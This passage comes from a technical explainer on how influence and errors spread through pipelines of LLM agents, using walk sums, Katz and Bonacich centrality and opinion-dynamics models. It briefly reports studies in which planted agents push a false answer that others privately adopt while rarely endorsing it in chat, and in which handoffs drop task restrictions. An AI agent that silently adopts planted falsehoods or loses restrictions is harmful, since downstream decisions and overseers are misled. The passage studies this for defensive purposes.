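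The pattern also doesn't explain why the share passed on rose along the chain, from 0.61 to 0.74. Judgments should move closer together as a disturbance shrinks, and agents correct a larger share of small disagreements, so the share passed on should have fallen. Chance could explain the rise, and so could disagreements that existed between the models before any of them read a comment.

People seem to behave differently. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. Other evidence also suggests that language models give disagreement a lot of weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that received contradicting advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would have, compared with 1.1 times as much when the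 advice agreed.

The averages also hide some all-or-nothing behavior. In 58% of the 366 handoffs, the receiver copied the inherited judgment exactly, and in 22% it reverted fully to its own judgment. The average still fits a fixed ratio, but this behavior makes any one run hard to predict.

Zeng's relays offer a rough comparison, because those agents had no evidence of their own about the name. The wrong name's survival rate works out at 94–100% for each of the three handoffs, and the correct name did about as well in the matched chains. Hsu and colleagues' agents could check the inherited judgment against a large file of evidence, and they passed on around two-thirds of the shift each time. The instructions also differed, since Zeng told agents to copy faithfully and Hsu and colleagues told them to form their own judgment. Even so, both results suggest that a receiver needs some independent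 access to the evidence to weaken an error. Hsu and colleagues add that their data can't rule out that the agents were returning to a model's general leaning on recalls rather than to the evidence in each case.

### What the message contains and who sent it

Hsu and colleagues also varied what each agent passed on. These versions had no matched chains without comments, so the table shows how far, on average, the second and third agents' judgments were from those they made from the evidence alone.

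| Message to the next agent | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Judgment, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
| Judgment and confidence only | +0.021 |

Removing the reason cut the shift by almost four-fifths, while removing the numbers cut it by less than a third. A reason can state a conclusion in words, so we can't tell whether its effect came from the argument, the wording or the conclusion. The prompt also told agents that the earlier judgment was "for reference only", which probably made a bare number easier to ignore.

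Having agents exchange only numbers would block a good deal of manipulation, but a receiver would also lose the reasons it needs to recognize a sound correction. Summaries can also lose information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports tests in which one agent had to tell the next about a restriction on the task. When the message put a deadline ahead of the restriction, or summarized it in a way that left the approval to someone downstream, a model acting as auditor found that information had been lost in 28% of handoffs. Nothing was lost when the next agent received the restriction directly.

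The format can make the first handoff different from later ones. Zeng's weak model kept 80% of the facts when it first converted a brief into JSON, a format with labeled fields, then lost about 5 more percentage points over the next five handoffs. With ordinary prose and an instruction to be precise, it kept 96% at first but then lost more than 14 points. A single weight for all JSON handoffs would be too high for the first and too low for the rest.

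How often a receiver copies a judgment also depends on which model sent it. When receivers in Hsu and colleagues' study disagreed with a judgment, they copied it 76% of the time if the sender was the same model and 53% of the time if it was a different one. The average disagreement was about the same in both groups. The prompt described the sender only as "a previous commentator", so a label can't explain the difference. A model may be influenced more by reasoning in its own style. Single-model chains also kept more of the shift than mixed chains (0.116 against 0.079), but that difference was not statistically significant.

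Labels alone can change how often a model adopts other agents' answers, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other agents. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the agents had no group label, 16.7% when the label put them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in another group. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabeled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect. If a pipeline shows agents each other's names or roles, the test should include those names or roles too.

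### What agents say and what they would answer

An agent may be influenced without saying so. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers used a separate call to ask each of the other agents for its answer, and the group never saw the reply.

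When three agents pushed the false answer, the others gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. By the end, 60.5% of them gave it privately, compared with 44.8% when one agent pushed it and 0.6% when none did. Most of the agents that had changed their answer either ignored the false claim in the chat or treated it as merely plausible.

Huang and colleagues told agents to answer the private question using both their own knowledge and the discussion, so the agents might only have been reporting the group's view. When the researchers asked again for the answer that each agent itself believed, 86% of the false answers stayed false. The gap also remained when no message came between an agent's statement and the private question, so a later change of mind doesn't explain it. Some of the gap may still be a scoring problem, because a model assigned all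 the labels and, Huang and colleagues say, could have missed subtle endorsements in the chat.

Whether to measure an agent's message or its private answer depends on what happens next. If the message goes to another agent, the weight should describe the message, because the next agent can't read the private answer. If the agent is about to make a decision or write the final report, the private answer is probably a better guide. Predicting those decisions from endorsements in the chat could understate adoption by a factor of 2.6.

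An agent that privately changes its answer may still affect other agents through what it writes. An agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when none of the other ordinary agents had switched to 66% when at least five had. Some false answers are easier to believe than others, which would also produce this pattern, so the figures don't show how much the agents influenced each other.

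A model's knowledge is a poor substitute for measuring how much weight it gives other agents' answers. The models Hy3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers to one set of questions before the discussion. When three agents pushed the false answer, Hy3 gave up 25% of the answers it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

### How errors in the weights multiply

When we multiply weights along a route, small errors in them compound. Over four handoffs, the product is 46% too high if each weight is 10% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), and 34% too low if each is 10% too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each weight is typically off by 10% in a random direction, the product is typically off by about 20%.

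More runs reduce random errors but not an error that affects every weight in the same way, which the replica control is meant to catch. Suppose we plant a change of 0.5 on a content scale and it changes the receiver's output by 0.2, for a true weight of 0.4. If ordinary variation between runs adds another 0.1 to the measured difference, the measured weight is 0.6. After four such handoffs, the predicted influence is 13% instead of 2.6%, five times too high.

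If a judge misses a tenth of every change but scores both the sender and the receiver, the error cancels when we divide the receiver's change by the sender's. If we instead use the known size of the planted change for the sender and the judge only for the receiver, the weight is 10% too low.

Even careful measurements can leave a wide range of estimates for how much influence remains. If we extend Hsu and colleagues' chain to four handoffs, about 14% of the original shift remains at the first measured ratio, 0.61, and about 30% at the second, 0.74.

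## Adding up every route: the Katz and Bonacich sums

Now that every handoff in the five-agent example has a weight, we can calculate how much the publisher's copy changes when the reader's notes change by 1 unit.

### From reader to publisher

The plain chain runs from reader to analyst to writer to reviewer to publisher. Each of its four handoffs has a weight of 0.6, so the reader's influence on the publisher is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296, or about 0.130.

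The writer also sees the notes directly. This shorter route has an influence of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108, and adding that to the chain's influence gives 0.2376, or about 0.238.

If the reviewer returns the draft once, a change can also travel from writer to reviewer and back before it moves on. This detour multiplies the change by the loop gain, which is the product of the weights around the loop, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Both routes can include the detour, so it adds 0.2376 × 0.3 = 0.0713, for a total of about 0.309. In the unrolled graph, the second draft's change of 0.858 passes through two more handoffs, each with a weight of 0.6, which gives the same total.

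Two returns raise the total to 0.330, and three raise it to 0.337. With no limit on returns, we multiply 0.2376 by the endless sum *S* = 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … Everything after the 1 is 0.3 times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + 0.3*S*, which gives *S* = 1/0.7. The influence is therefore 0.2376/0.7, or about 0.339, and the first return accounts for 70% of what the loop adds.

These totals assume that the writer rereads the notes and the analysis for each draft. If the writer worked only from the corrected copy, a single return would leave 0.071.

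### The same sum as a matrix formula

Listing routes by hand soon becomes impractical, but the powers of *W* already contain the totals for each number of handoffs. Adding them all up gives

*I* + *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …

*I* is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It represents walks with no handoffs, since a 1-unit change in an agent's output counts as a 1-unit effect on that same output.

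To find the sum, stop after *W*ᵐ and multiply by (*I* − *W*). Nearly all the terms cancel:

(*I* − *W*)(*I* + *W* + … + *W*ᵐ) = *I* − *W*ᵐ⁺¹

If *W*ᵐ⁺¹ shrinks to zero as *m* grows, only *I* is left on the right side, so the full sum is the inverse matrix (*I* − *W*)⁻¹. The powers shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of *W* is below 1. In the example, the spectral radius is √0.3, about 0.55.

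We can get one column of the inverse by solving a few ordinary equations. Set the change in the reader's output to 1. The analyst then changes by 0.6. The writer changes by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 times the reviewer's change, and the reviewer changes by 0.6 times the writer's. Substituting gives writer = 0.66 + 0.3 × writer, so the writer changes by 0.943, the reviewer by 0.566 and the publisher by 0.339. Here is the whole inverse:

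| Total influence | from Reader | from Analyst | from Writer | from Reviewer | from Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **on Reader** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **on Analyst** | 0.600 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **on Writer** | 0.943 | 0.857 | 1.429 | 0.714 | 0 |
| **on Reviewer** | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.857 | 1.429 | 0 |
| **on Publisher** | 0.339 | 0.309 | 0.514 | 0.857 | 1 |

Murray-Watters and colleagues call this matrix the diffusion propagator. They derive it from a process in which each agent receives the same outside input at every step, along with the weighted outputs of its neighbors. This is the matrix version of the example in which the writer rereads the notes for every draft.

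The inverse can exist even when the sum diverges. If the weight from reviewer to writer were 2, the loop gain would be 1.2 and each trip round the loop would add more than the last. The formula would still give 0.2376/(1 − 1.2) = −1.19, a negative influence even though every weight is positive. It is therefore important to check the spectral radius before trusting the inverse.

### Katz: one factor for every link

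The sum comes from sociology, where researchers used to measure a person's status by counting how many people named them. In *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, Katz (1953) wanted to also account for who named them. His example is a group of six people who might be asked, for example, who "really know[s] what is going on".

Katz gave every link the same attenuation factor, *a*, which he interpreted as the probability that the link works. If links work independently, a chain of *k* links works with probability *a*ᵏ. The adjacency matrix *C* has a 1 for each link and a 0 everywhere else. Katz's sum is *aC* + *a*²*C*² + … = (*I* − *aC*)⁻¹ − *I*, which is the earlier formula with *W* = *aC*, minus the walks with no handoffs. The sum converges if *a* is less than 1 divided by the spectral radius of *C*.

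In the six-person example, that spectral radius is below 1.7, so any *a* up to about 0.58 is safe, and Katz used 0.5. Four people name F and only two name A, but A has a slightly higher total, 13 against 12.6, because the two who name A are D and F, who have plenty of support themselves.

If each use of a link is a separate attempt, a total of 13 is the expected number of working chains, not a probability.

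Katz didn't measure *a* but recommended setting 1/*a* between the spectral radius and about twice that value. He expected the right choice to depend on the group and the news. For example, he suggested that news that the new high-school principal was unmarried and handsome might excite a ladies' garden club but hardly interest a chamber of commerce lunch. If *a* varied between links, he wrote, more complicated models would be necessary. A matrix of separately measured weights is one such model.

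A single factor can give a nearly correct total while getting the contributions of individual routes wrong. The six weights in the running example average 0.533. Using that value for every handoff puts the reader's influence on the publisher at 0.325, close to the true 0.339. But the plain chain's contribution falls from 0.130 to 0.081, and the shortcut route's rises from 0.108 to 0.152. Someone relying on these figures to decide whether to remove the shortcut would overestimate the benefit.

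A common factor is more reasonable when all the agents do the same job. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had groups of 30 agents post arguments about climate change, vaccines or gun control, then tried to predict how the agents' opinions would change. On new runs, fitting a separate weight for every link predicted about as well as using one overall weight split equally among neighbors. In one test with Llama 3.1, the separate weights increased the average error from 0.249 to 0.310, which looks like overfitting. Links in a pipeline of specialists differ more, so separate weights would probably help more there.

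Katz also mentions a shortcut for checking convergence. With no negative weights, the spectral radius can't exceed the largest row sum or the largest column sum, so the series converges if either is below 1. The series can still converge if neither is. In the running example, the writer's row adds up to 1.4 and the reviewer's column to 1.1, but the spectral radius is 0.55.

### A score is not an answer about two agents

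Katz's index is a centrality score, which ranks agents by their summed influence on the group. *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (2026) describes it as an agent's direct and indirect influence added up over all agents. To get the score from the table of total influence, add each column and subtract the 1 for the walk of no handoffs:

| Agent | Katz-style score | Influence on the publisher |
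|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2.45 | 0.339 |
| Reviewer | 2.00 | 0.857 |
| Writer | 1.80 | 0.514 |
| Analyst | 1.68 | 0.309 |
| Publisher | 0 | (its own output) |

The reader has the highest score because it influences four other agents, but the reviewer influences the published copy two and a half times as much as the reader does. To find which agent's mistakes would do the most damage to the final report, we should look along the publisher's row of the inverse. The score is more useful when every agent's output matters, as in a debate where they all vote.

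Scores also include influence that returns to its source. Through the loop, this adds 0.43 to both the writer's and the reviewer's scores. Without it, the analyst would move from fourth place to second.

### Bonacich: when strong neighbors make you weaker

An agent with well-connected neighbors usually receives more influence, but in bargaining such neighbors can be a disadvantage. In *Power and Centrality*, Bonacich (1987) set out to explain experiments by Karen Cook and colleagues in which people traded in pairs along fixed links. In one network, the profitable links formed the line F–E–D–E–F. A pair could split 24 points, and each person could make only one deal per round.

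D is in the middle and ranks first on the usual measures of centrality, but the E's did best. They averaged 15.4 of the 24 points when they traded with an F and 14.0 when they traded with D. An F has no other good trading partner, so an E can demand a larger share. D has two possible partners, but each of them can trade with an F instead.

Bonacich's score is

α(*R* + β*R*² + β²*R*³ + …)**1**

where *R* is the matrix of ties and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up each row. α only rescales the scores. β plays the part of Katz's *a*, except that it can be negative, in which case a tie to a well-connected neighbor lowers your score. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, D scores 6.9, each E 6.2 and each F 3.5. With β = −0.4, the scores are 0.8 for D, 1.5 for each E and 0.4 for each F, which puts the E's on top. The order of D and F also fits the experiment, where E's got less out of D than out of F.

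When β is negative, direct ties still count positively because the series starts with *R*, which has no β in front of it. Walks of two links count negatively, and walks of three count positively again. The manual for the network software igraph, under *power centrality*, describes even walks as positive and odd ones as negative, which is correct only if we count powers of β rather than links.

In *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, Bonacich argues that the sign of β should depend on the kind of relationship. It should be positive for things that spread, such as information, and negative where people gain from neighbors with few alternatives. Competition alone doesn't make β negative, since college teams rise in the rankings by playing highly ranked opponents. Rodan replies that in some networks positive and negative values give almost identical scores, so a good fit to the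 data may not reveal which sign is right. With AI agents, we can measure the sign of each handoff directly.

### Agents that push back

Suppose we replace the shortcut in the running example with a skeptic, an agent instructed to argue against the notes. When the forecast in the notes rises by 1 unit, the skeptic's forecast falls by 0.6, so this handoff has a weight of −0.6. The writer gives the skeptic a weight of 0.6.

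The route through the analyst now carries 0.36 to the writer and the route through the skeptic carries −0.36, so the reader's total influence on the writer is zero. A matched-run test would find no average change in the draft, even though four fairly strong handoffs connect the two agents. If the skeptic crashed or somebody changed its instructions, the total would be 0.36. A total near zero can therefore come from strong routes that cancel only as long as none of them changes.

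Two handoffs with negative weights restore the original direction, because the product of their weights is positive. A loop with one negative weight makes the total alternately fall and rise with each return. If the reviewer overcorrects, so that its weight on the writer is −0.5, the original pipeline's total is 0.238 with no returns, 0.166 with one, 0.188 with two and 0.181 with three. It converges to 0.2376/1.3, or about 0.183. The loop reduces the reader's influence, and the reduction is larger after an odd number of returns than after an even number.

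Language models show little sign of pushing back by default. All five models in Yang's opinion experiment had positive weights, as did the handoffs in Hsu and colleagues' chain. We should expect negative weights mainly where the instructions call for opposition.

### Which letter means what

*Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations* (Bonacich and Lloyd, 2001) uses α for the attenuation factor that Bonacich had earlier called β. It also adds a term for the status each person has from outside the network, which the online encyclopedia MathWorld writes as β.

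| Source | Attenuation per link | Other symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Katz | *a* | none |
| Bonacich; igraph | β | α rescales all the scores |
| Bonacich and Lloyd | α | *e* is outside status |
| MathWorld | α | β is outside status |
| Bovet and Makse | α | none |

The safest way to identify the attenuation factor, whatever its name, is to find the number that the formula raises to higher powers as walks get longer.

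For positive factors, the scores differ only in scale or by a constant. Multiplying Bonacich's score with α = 1 by β gives Katz's score, and Bonacich and Lloyd's score is 1 higher than Katz's when everyone's outside status is 1. Bonacich wrote that Katz gave his factor no interpretation, but Katz's paper explicitly treats it as a probability.

### Friedkin and Johnsen: agents with a view of their own

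The same inverse appears in Friedkin and Johnsen's model of opinion change. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of two things: a weighted average of the opinions it reads, and the opinion it started with. Write *P* for the table of reading weights, whose rows each add up to 1, and *S* for a diagonal matrix of the shares that agents give to others. If the opinions settle, they settle at

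*y* = (*I* − *SP*)⁻¹(*I* − *S*)*y*₀

where *y*₀ is the list of starting opinions. This is the walk sum with *W* = *SP*, applied to the part of each starting opinion that its owner holds on to.

Suppose an analyst and a reviewer read each other's growth forecasts, and each gives 70% weight to the other's forecast and 30% to its own starting forecast. The analyst starts at 10% and the reviewer at 20%, and they settle at 14.1% and 15.9%. If the analyst had started at 11%, they would have settled at 14.7% and 16.3%. The analyst's starting forecast therefore has an influence of 0.59 on its own final forecast and 0.41 on the reviewer's.

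If neither agent held on to its starting view, the spectral radius would be exactly 1 and the walk sum would be infinite. The opinions would still stay between 10% and 20%, so an infinite sum doesn't always mean that outputs grow without limit. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), one agent with some attachment to its starting view is enough to bring the spectral radius below 1, provided that influence can travel from every agent to every other.

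Language models may be pulled more toward an opinion that all copies of the model share than toward their own starting opinion. In Probine and colleagues' groups, the weight on an agent's assigned starting opinion was never above 0.04, although the prompts kept repeating it. The shared opinion on each topic had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, and including it reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. This pull might come from training, but it could also come from the prompts or the way the researchers scored opinions.

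A constant pull like this cancels out when we compare matched runs, but it leaves less weight for other agents. Gemma 3 agents discussing gun control gave their neighbors' average opinion a weight of 0.16 and their own latest opinion 0.66. If that average moved by 1 unit and stayed there, an agent would eventually move by about 0.16/(1 − 0.66), or roughly 0.5. For Llama 3.1 on the same topic, the figure is about 0.01, so two copies of Llama would barely influence each other, however many rounds the discussion lasted.

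In all nine combinations of model and topic, the weights on neighbors and on the agent's own latest opinion add up to between 0.61 and 0.83, so the walk sum converges. This is weak evidence that real agents don't amplify each other, because Probine and colleagues required all the weights to add up to 1, which ruled out growth in their model.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) instead makes each agent follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. Software outside the language model stores and updates each agent's opinion as a number, and the model turns opinions into messages. Every model distorted the opinions it put into words. Llama shifted them all downward, which would cancel out in matched runs. The GPT models exaggerated both positive and negative opinions, which a larger weight could roughly capture. Claude exaggerated negative opinions more than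 positive ones, so a single weight can't describe how it passes on both.

### Communicability: a steeper discount

Communicability is another sum over walks, but it divides the contribution of walks with *k* handoffs by *k*! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × *k*):

*I* + *W* + *W*²/2! + *W*³/3! + …

This is the matrix exponential, *e*^*W*. The factorials eventually outgrow any fixed weights, so the sum is always finite. Bovet and Makse describe a score based on its diagonal, which counts the walks that return to a node and favors short ones.

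In the running example, the shortcut route contributes 0.108/6 and the plain chain 0.1296/24. With the loop, the total is 0.024, about a fourteenth of the ordinary sum of 0.339. The factorials make sense for the process that Zamora-López and Gilson associate with this formula, in which every node passes on influence continuously. A four-step walk then has to fit all its steps, in order, into the same unit of time as a one-step walk. A pipeline waits for each agent to finish, so there is no reason to divide by 24. Communicability also gives a finite total for a loop whose influence would actually grow without limit, so it is a poor way to detect such loops.

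### Fixed weights, separate routes and no memory

The walk sum assumes that weights are fixed, that the effects of different routes add up, and that an agent responds only to what it currently reads. Language-model agents can break all three assumptions.

Weights change if the agents or their software choose what to read. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, built a system that recalculates each agent's reading list every round, favoring sources with high Katz–Bonacich scores. A setting controls how strongly it favors them. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue, and the most prominent agent was confidently wrong. Letting agents read more widely raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points on the same underlying network, so weights from the narrow setting would have been useless for predicting what happened under the wide one.

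A linear model can still work if we update the weights. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues used a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model with a new weight matrix each round, and it explained 74% of the variation in the groups' average estimates. They fitted each agent's attachment to its starting view after the run, so this wasn't a pure forecast. A model can also predict the group average accurately and still be wrong about a particular pair of agents.

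They also prove a limit on how far small errors can build up. If each agent's answer is within δ of the model's prediction in every round, and no agent gives more than a share λ of its weight to others, the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − λ). This follows from the same geometric series as before, because each round adds a new error of at most δ and multiplies the old error by at most λ. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.7, the limit is about 0.17. It becomes infinite when an agent follows others completely (λ = 1).

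Adding up routes overstates influence when the routes carry the same information. The writer's three incoming weights add up to 1.4, so if the notes, the analysis and the corrected copy all raised a cost figure by $10 billion, the estimated increase in the writer's figure would be $14 billion. A writer that copied the figure would raise it by only $10 billion. Scaling the three weights down to add up to 1 reduces the reader's total influence on the publisher from 0.339 to 0.216. That reduction may be too large for other kinds of change, because three independent arguments can be more persuasive than one.

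We can include some kinds of memory in *W*. If the writer keeps its previous draft in context and gives it a weight of 0.2, we put 0.2 in its diagonal entry. With unlimited returns and the other weights unchanged, the reader's influence on the publisher rises to 0.2376/(1 − 0.2 − 0.3), or about 0.475. But a fixed weight can't represent a writer that remembers why it rejected a figure and refuses to accept it again. Modeling that writer requires a separate weight for each draft, which only the unrolled graph allows.

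## How fast influence falls with distance, and what eigenvalues tell you

The inverse matrix gives the influence between any two agents, but not a general rule such as "each extra handoff removes a third". A rule would help with systems too large to map in full. Such a rule is hard to find because longer walks each carry less influence, but there are more of them.

Suppose 99 agents each write one chapter of a manual. Each agent keeps revising its chapter after reading the chapters just before and after it, and gives each of them a weight of 0.3. This is a two-way chain. A change in a chapter near the middle can reach the chapter four places along in four handoffs, or in six if it takes one step in the wrong direction on the way:

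| Handoffs | Number of walks | Influence of each walk | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.00073 | 0.0044 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.000066 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.0000059 | 0.0007 |

Walks of all lengths add up to 0.0154, nearly twice the influence of the shortest walk alone.

### Three rates in one chain

We can find the true rate of decline without counting walks. Suppose influence changes by a factor *r* with each place along the chain. An agent some way from the source reads one neighbor that is closer to the source and one that is further away. If the closer neighbor changes by 1 unit, the agent changes by *r* and the further neighbor by *r*². The agent's change comes from those two neighbors, so

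*r* = 0.3 + 0.3*r*²

The equation has two solutions, 1/3 and 3, but 3 would make influence grow with distance, so *r* = 1/3. An agent's total influence on itself is 1.25, so its influence on an agent *d* places away is 1.25 × (1/3)ᵈ.

The shortest walk's contribution is multiplied by 0.3 with each place away from the source, so it falls slightly faster than the true influence, which includes detours. The spectral radius, about 0.6, is much further off because it measures how fast the whole disturbance shrinks with each handoff, wherever the disturbance is. After two handoffs, a 1-unit change has become 0.09 two places to the left, 0.09 two places to the right and 0.18 back at the source. These add up to 0.36, or 0.6², but half of that total is back where it started. A spectral radius of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the influence survives each step away from the source.

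### Deriving a formula for any network

Murray-Watters and colleagues looked for a rule that works for networks of any shape. They write the weight matrix as *W* = *γB*, where *γ* is a common attenuation factor and *B* contains the relative weights. Take a sender *j* and a receiver *i* that are *d* handoffs apart. The total influence of *j* on *i* is the walk sum's entry for that pair:

*T*ᵢⱼ = [*I* + *γB* + *γ*²*B*² + …]ᵢⱼ

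No walk shorter than *d* handoffs connects the two agents, so the first *d* terms are zero for this pair. The sum starts at the term for *d* handoffs:

*T*ᵢⱼ = [*γ*ᵈ*B*ᵈ + *γ*ᵈ⁺¹*B*ᵈ⁺¹ + …]ᵢⱼ

Every remaining term contains *γ*ᵈ*B*ᵈ. If we take that out as a factor, what is left is the original walk sum, which equals the inverse matrix:

*T*ᵢⱼ = [*γ*ᵈ*B*ᵈ(*I* − *γB*)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ

This is still exact. If *B* has a full set of eigenvectors, the patterns that it only rescales, we can split the change at *j* into them. When *B* multiplies a pattern by λ, *γ*ᵈ*B*ᵈ multiplies it by (*γ*λ)ᵈ, and the inverse multiplies it by 1 + *γ*λ + (*γ*λ)² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*λ). The total influence is the sum of these contributions over all the eigenvectors.

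The approximation keeps only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue:

*T*ᵢⱼ ≈ (*γ*λ)ᵈ/(1 − *γ*λ) × *s*ᵢ × *q*ⱼ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of *B*, so if no weights are negative, *γ*λ is the spectral radius of *W*. The receiver's score, *s*ᵢ, is agent *i*'s entry in the eigenvector and measures how strongly the agent tends to receive influence from the whole network. The sender's score, *q*ⱼ, measures how much of a change at agent *j* lies along that eigenvector. If the two agents in every pair influence each other equally, each agent's two scores are the same.

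When the three agents A, B and C read each other with weights of 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.6 and the product of any two scores is 1/3. The formula gives A's influence on B as 0.6/0.4 × 1/3 = 0.5. The exact value is 0.577, and the difference of 0.077 comes from the other eigenvalue, −0.3.

The five-agent pipeline is a harder test because its only loop is between the writer and the reviewer:

| Reader's influence on | Distance | Formula | Exact |
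|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Writer | 1 | 1.058 | 0.943 |
| Reviewer | 2 | 0.635 | 0.566 |
| Publisher | 3 | 0.381 | 0.339 |

The formula's estimate is 12% too high for the three agents in or after the loop, which is good enough for many purposes. It is useless for the analyst, which reads the notes directly but has a score of zero as a receiver because it comes before the loop.

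### A test on school friendships

Murray-Watters and colleagues tested the formula on 84 friendship networks from AddHealth, a study of US adolescents. The networks range from 25 to 2,587 students and average 902. Each link means that one student named another as a friend, and the researchers assumed that the named friend influences the student who named them.

The researchers gave every link in a network the same weight, chosen to make the spectral radius 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, about 0.94 or about 0.97, and then compared the formula with the exact inverse. The test shows how the mathematics behaves on realistic network shapes. It doesn't show whether influence between students fades, because the researchers didn't measure that influence.

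The first result comes from the exact inverse and doesn't depend on the formula. When links ran in one direction, average influence fell almost exponentially for 5–10 steps. This pattern usually held until influence had fallen to between a tenth and a hundred-thousandth of its value for immediate neighbors. When the researchers made every link run both ways, the decline continued across the whole network, in some cases for 15–20 steps. By then influence was between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the far end of the curve is weak evidence.

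These are averages over all pairs at a given distance. Two students both three steps from the source can receive very different amounts of influence, which is why the formula uses the scores as well as the distance.

At a spectral radius of 0.5, the formula's typical correlation was about 0.4 in the two-way networks and 0.3 in the others. At 0.97, it was almost 0.9 in both. The paper describes these as correlations with the "true geodesic distances", meaning the numbers of steps between students. But influence falls as distance rises, so those correlations should be negative. The figures make more sense as correlations with the exact influence, which is the comparison the paper is meant to make. Even then, a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate values, because a formula that doubled every influence would still have a correlation of 1.

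Adding a second eigenvector helped a little. It helped most in two-way networks with a low spectral radius, where influence stays local and divisions between groups of friends matter more.

### Most accurate where it predicts the least decline

The correlations rise with the spectral radius because of the factor 1/(1 − *γ*λ). Suppose the two largest eigenvalues of *W* are 0.97 and 0.80. Their factors are 33 and 5, so the first eigenvector dominates. Halving every weight reduces the eigenvalues to 0.485 and 0.40 and the factors to 1.9 and 1.7, so the second eigenvector matters nearly as much as the first. In a related result, Benzi and Klymko (2013) proved in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* that Katz's ranking of the nodes approaches the ranking by the first eigenvector as the spectral radius approaches 1. As the attenuation factor approaches zero,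 it approaches a ranking by number of links.

At a spectral radius of 0.97, the formula's distance factor falls by only 3% per step. The formula becomes less reliable as the exponential decline it predicts gets steeper.

The distance factor also depends on the order of the steps in the derivation. If we had dropped the smaller eigenvectors before removing the *d* terms that are zero, the approximation would have been *s*ᵢ*q*ⱼ/(1 − *γ*λ), which has no distance factor. The two versions nearly agree when the spectral radius is close to 1, but otherwise they can differ a lot, and the derivation alone doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. So the formula does not prove that influence declines by a factor of *γ*λ per step.

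The chain of 99 authors shows how wrong that rate can be. For the middle author's influence on a neighbor, the formula gives 0.030, which is about 14 times too low, since the exact value is 0.417. Ten places away, it gives 0.00029, which is about 14 times too high, since the exact value is 0.000021. The chain's two largest eigenvalues are 0.5997 and 0.5988, and many others are close behind, so there is no good reason to keep only one.

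Murray-Watters and colleagues advise health program planners to concentrate on the close contacts of the people they target, because spillover should largely disappear beyond friends of friends. This is reasonable if influence is weak. At a spectral radius of 0.5, the distance factor drops to 0.25 after two steps. At 0.97 it is still 0.94, so any further decline has to come from the scores.

Benzi and Klymko point out that the scores also become extremely sensitive when the spectral radius is close to 1, even though the ranking settles down. If the true spectral radius is 0.97 and we overestimate every weight by 1%, the factor 1/(1 − *γ*λ) rises from 33 to 49. The formula may then rank the pairs correctly but overestimate every influence by almost 50%.

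The main eigenvector can also be concentrated on a small part of the network, such as the loop and the publisher in the five-agent pipeline. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) describes three ways this can happen, and recommends Katz's score as more robust because it draws on all the eigenvectors. A computer can find the exact inverse for a few dozen agents almost instantly, so there is little reason to calculate their influence with the one-eigenvector formula. The formula is more useful for networks with many thousands of members, or for working out which agents are likely to send and receive the most influence.

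### A guarantee from the incoming weights

Sometimes we need an upper bound on influence, even a loose one. The simplest comes from summing the absolute values of each agent's incoming weights. Let *g* be the largest of these sums, and suppose it is below 1.

If no agent's output has changed by more than 1 unit, then after one handoff no agent's output changes by more than *g*, and after *k* handoffs by more than *g*ᵏ. Influence needs at least *d* handoffs to travel a distance *d*, so the total is at most

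*g*ᵈ + *g*ᵈ⁺¹ + *g*ᵈ⁺² + … = *g*ᵈ/(1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.7, this limit is 2.33 for neighbors, 0.80 at a distance of four and 0.19 at a distance of eight.

The largest row sum is one matrix norm, a measure of how much a matrix can enlarge a set of changes. The largest column sum also works, and so does the spectral norm, which measures the size of a set of changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. The spectral norm is never smaller than the spectral radius and can be much larger.

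In the five-agent pipeline, the largest row and column sums are both above 1, so neither gives a guarantee. The spectral norm is about 0.96, so it does give one. But the upper limit it sets on the reader's influence on the publisher is about 21, far above the exact value of 0.339.

The row-sum limit has some practical advantages over the eigenvector formula. It works for one-way pipelines and for negative weights. It still holds if the weights change from call to call, provided that no agent's incoming weights ever add up to more than *g*. We only need to know how strongly each agent responds to everything it reads and the smallest number of handoffs between the two agents, not the whole graph. *Quasiseparable LU decay bounds for inverses of banded matrices* (2025) derives related limits from column sums, and notes that a theorem is hard to apply if it establishes only that some exponential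 limit exists.

### A sharper guarantee for equal two-way weights

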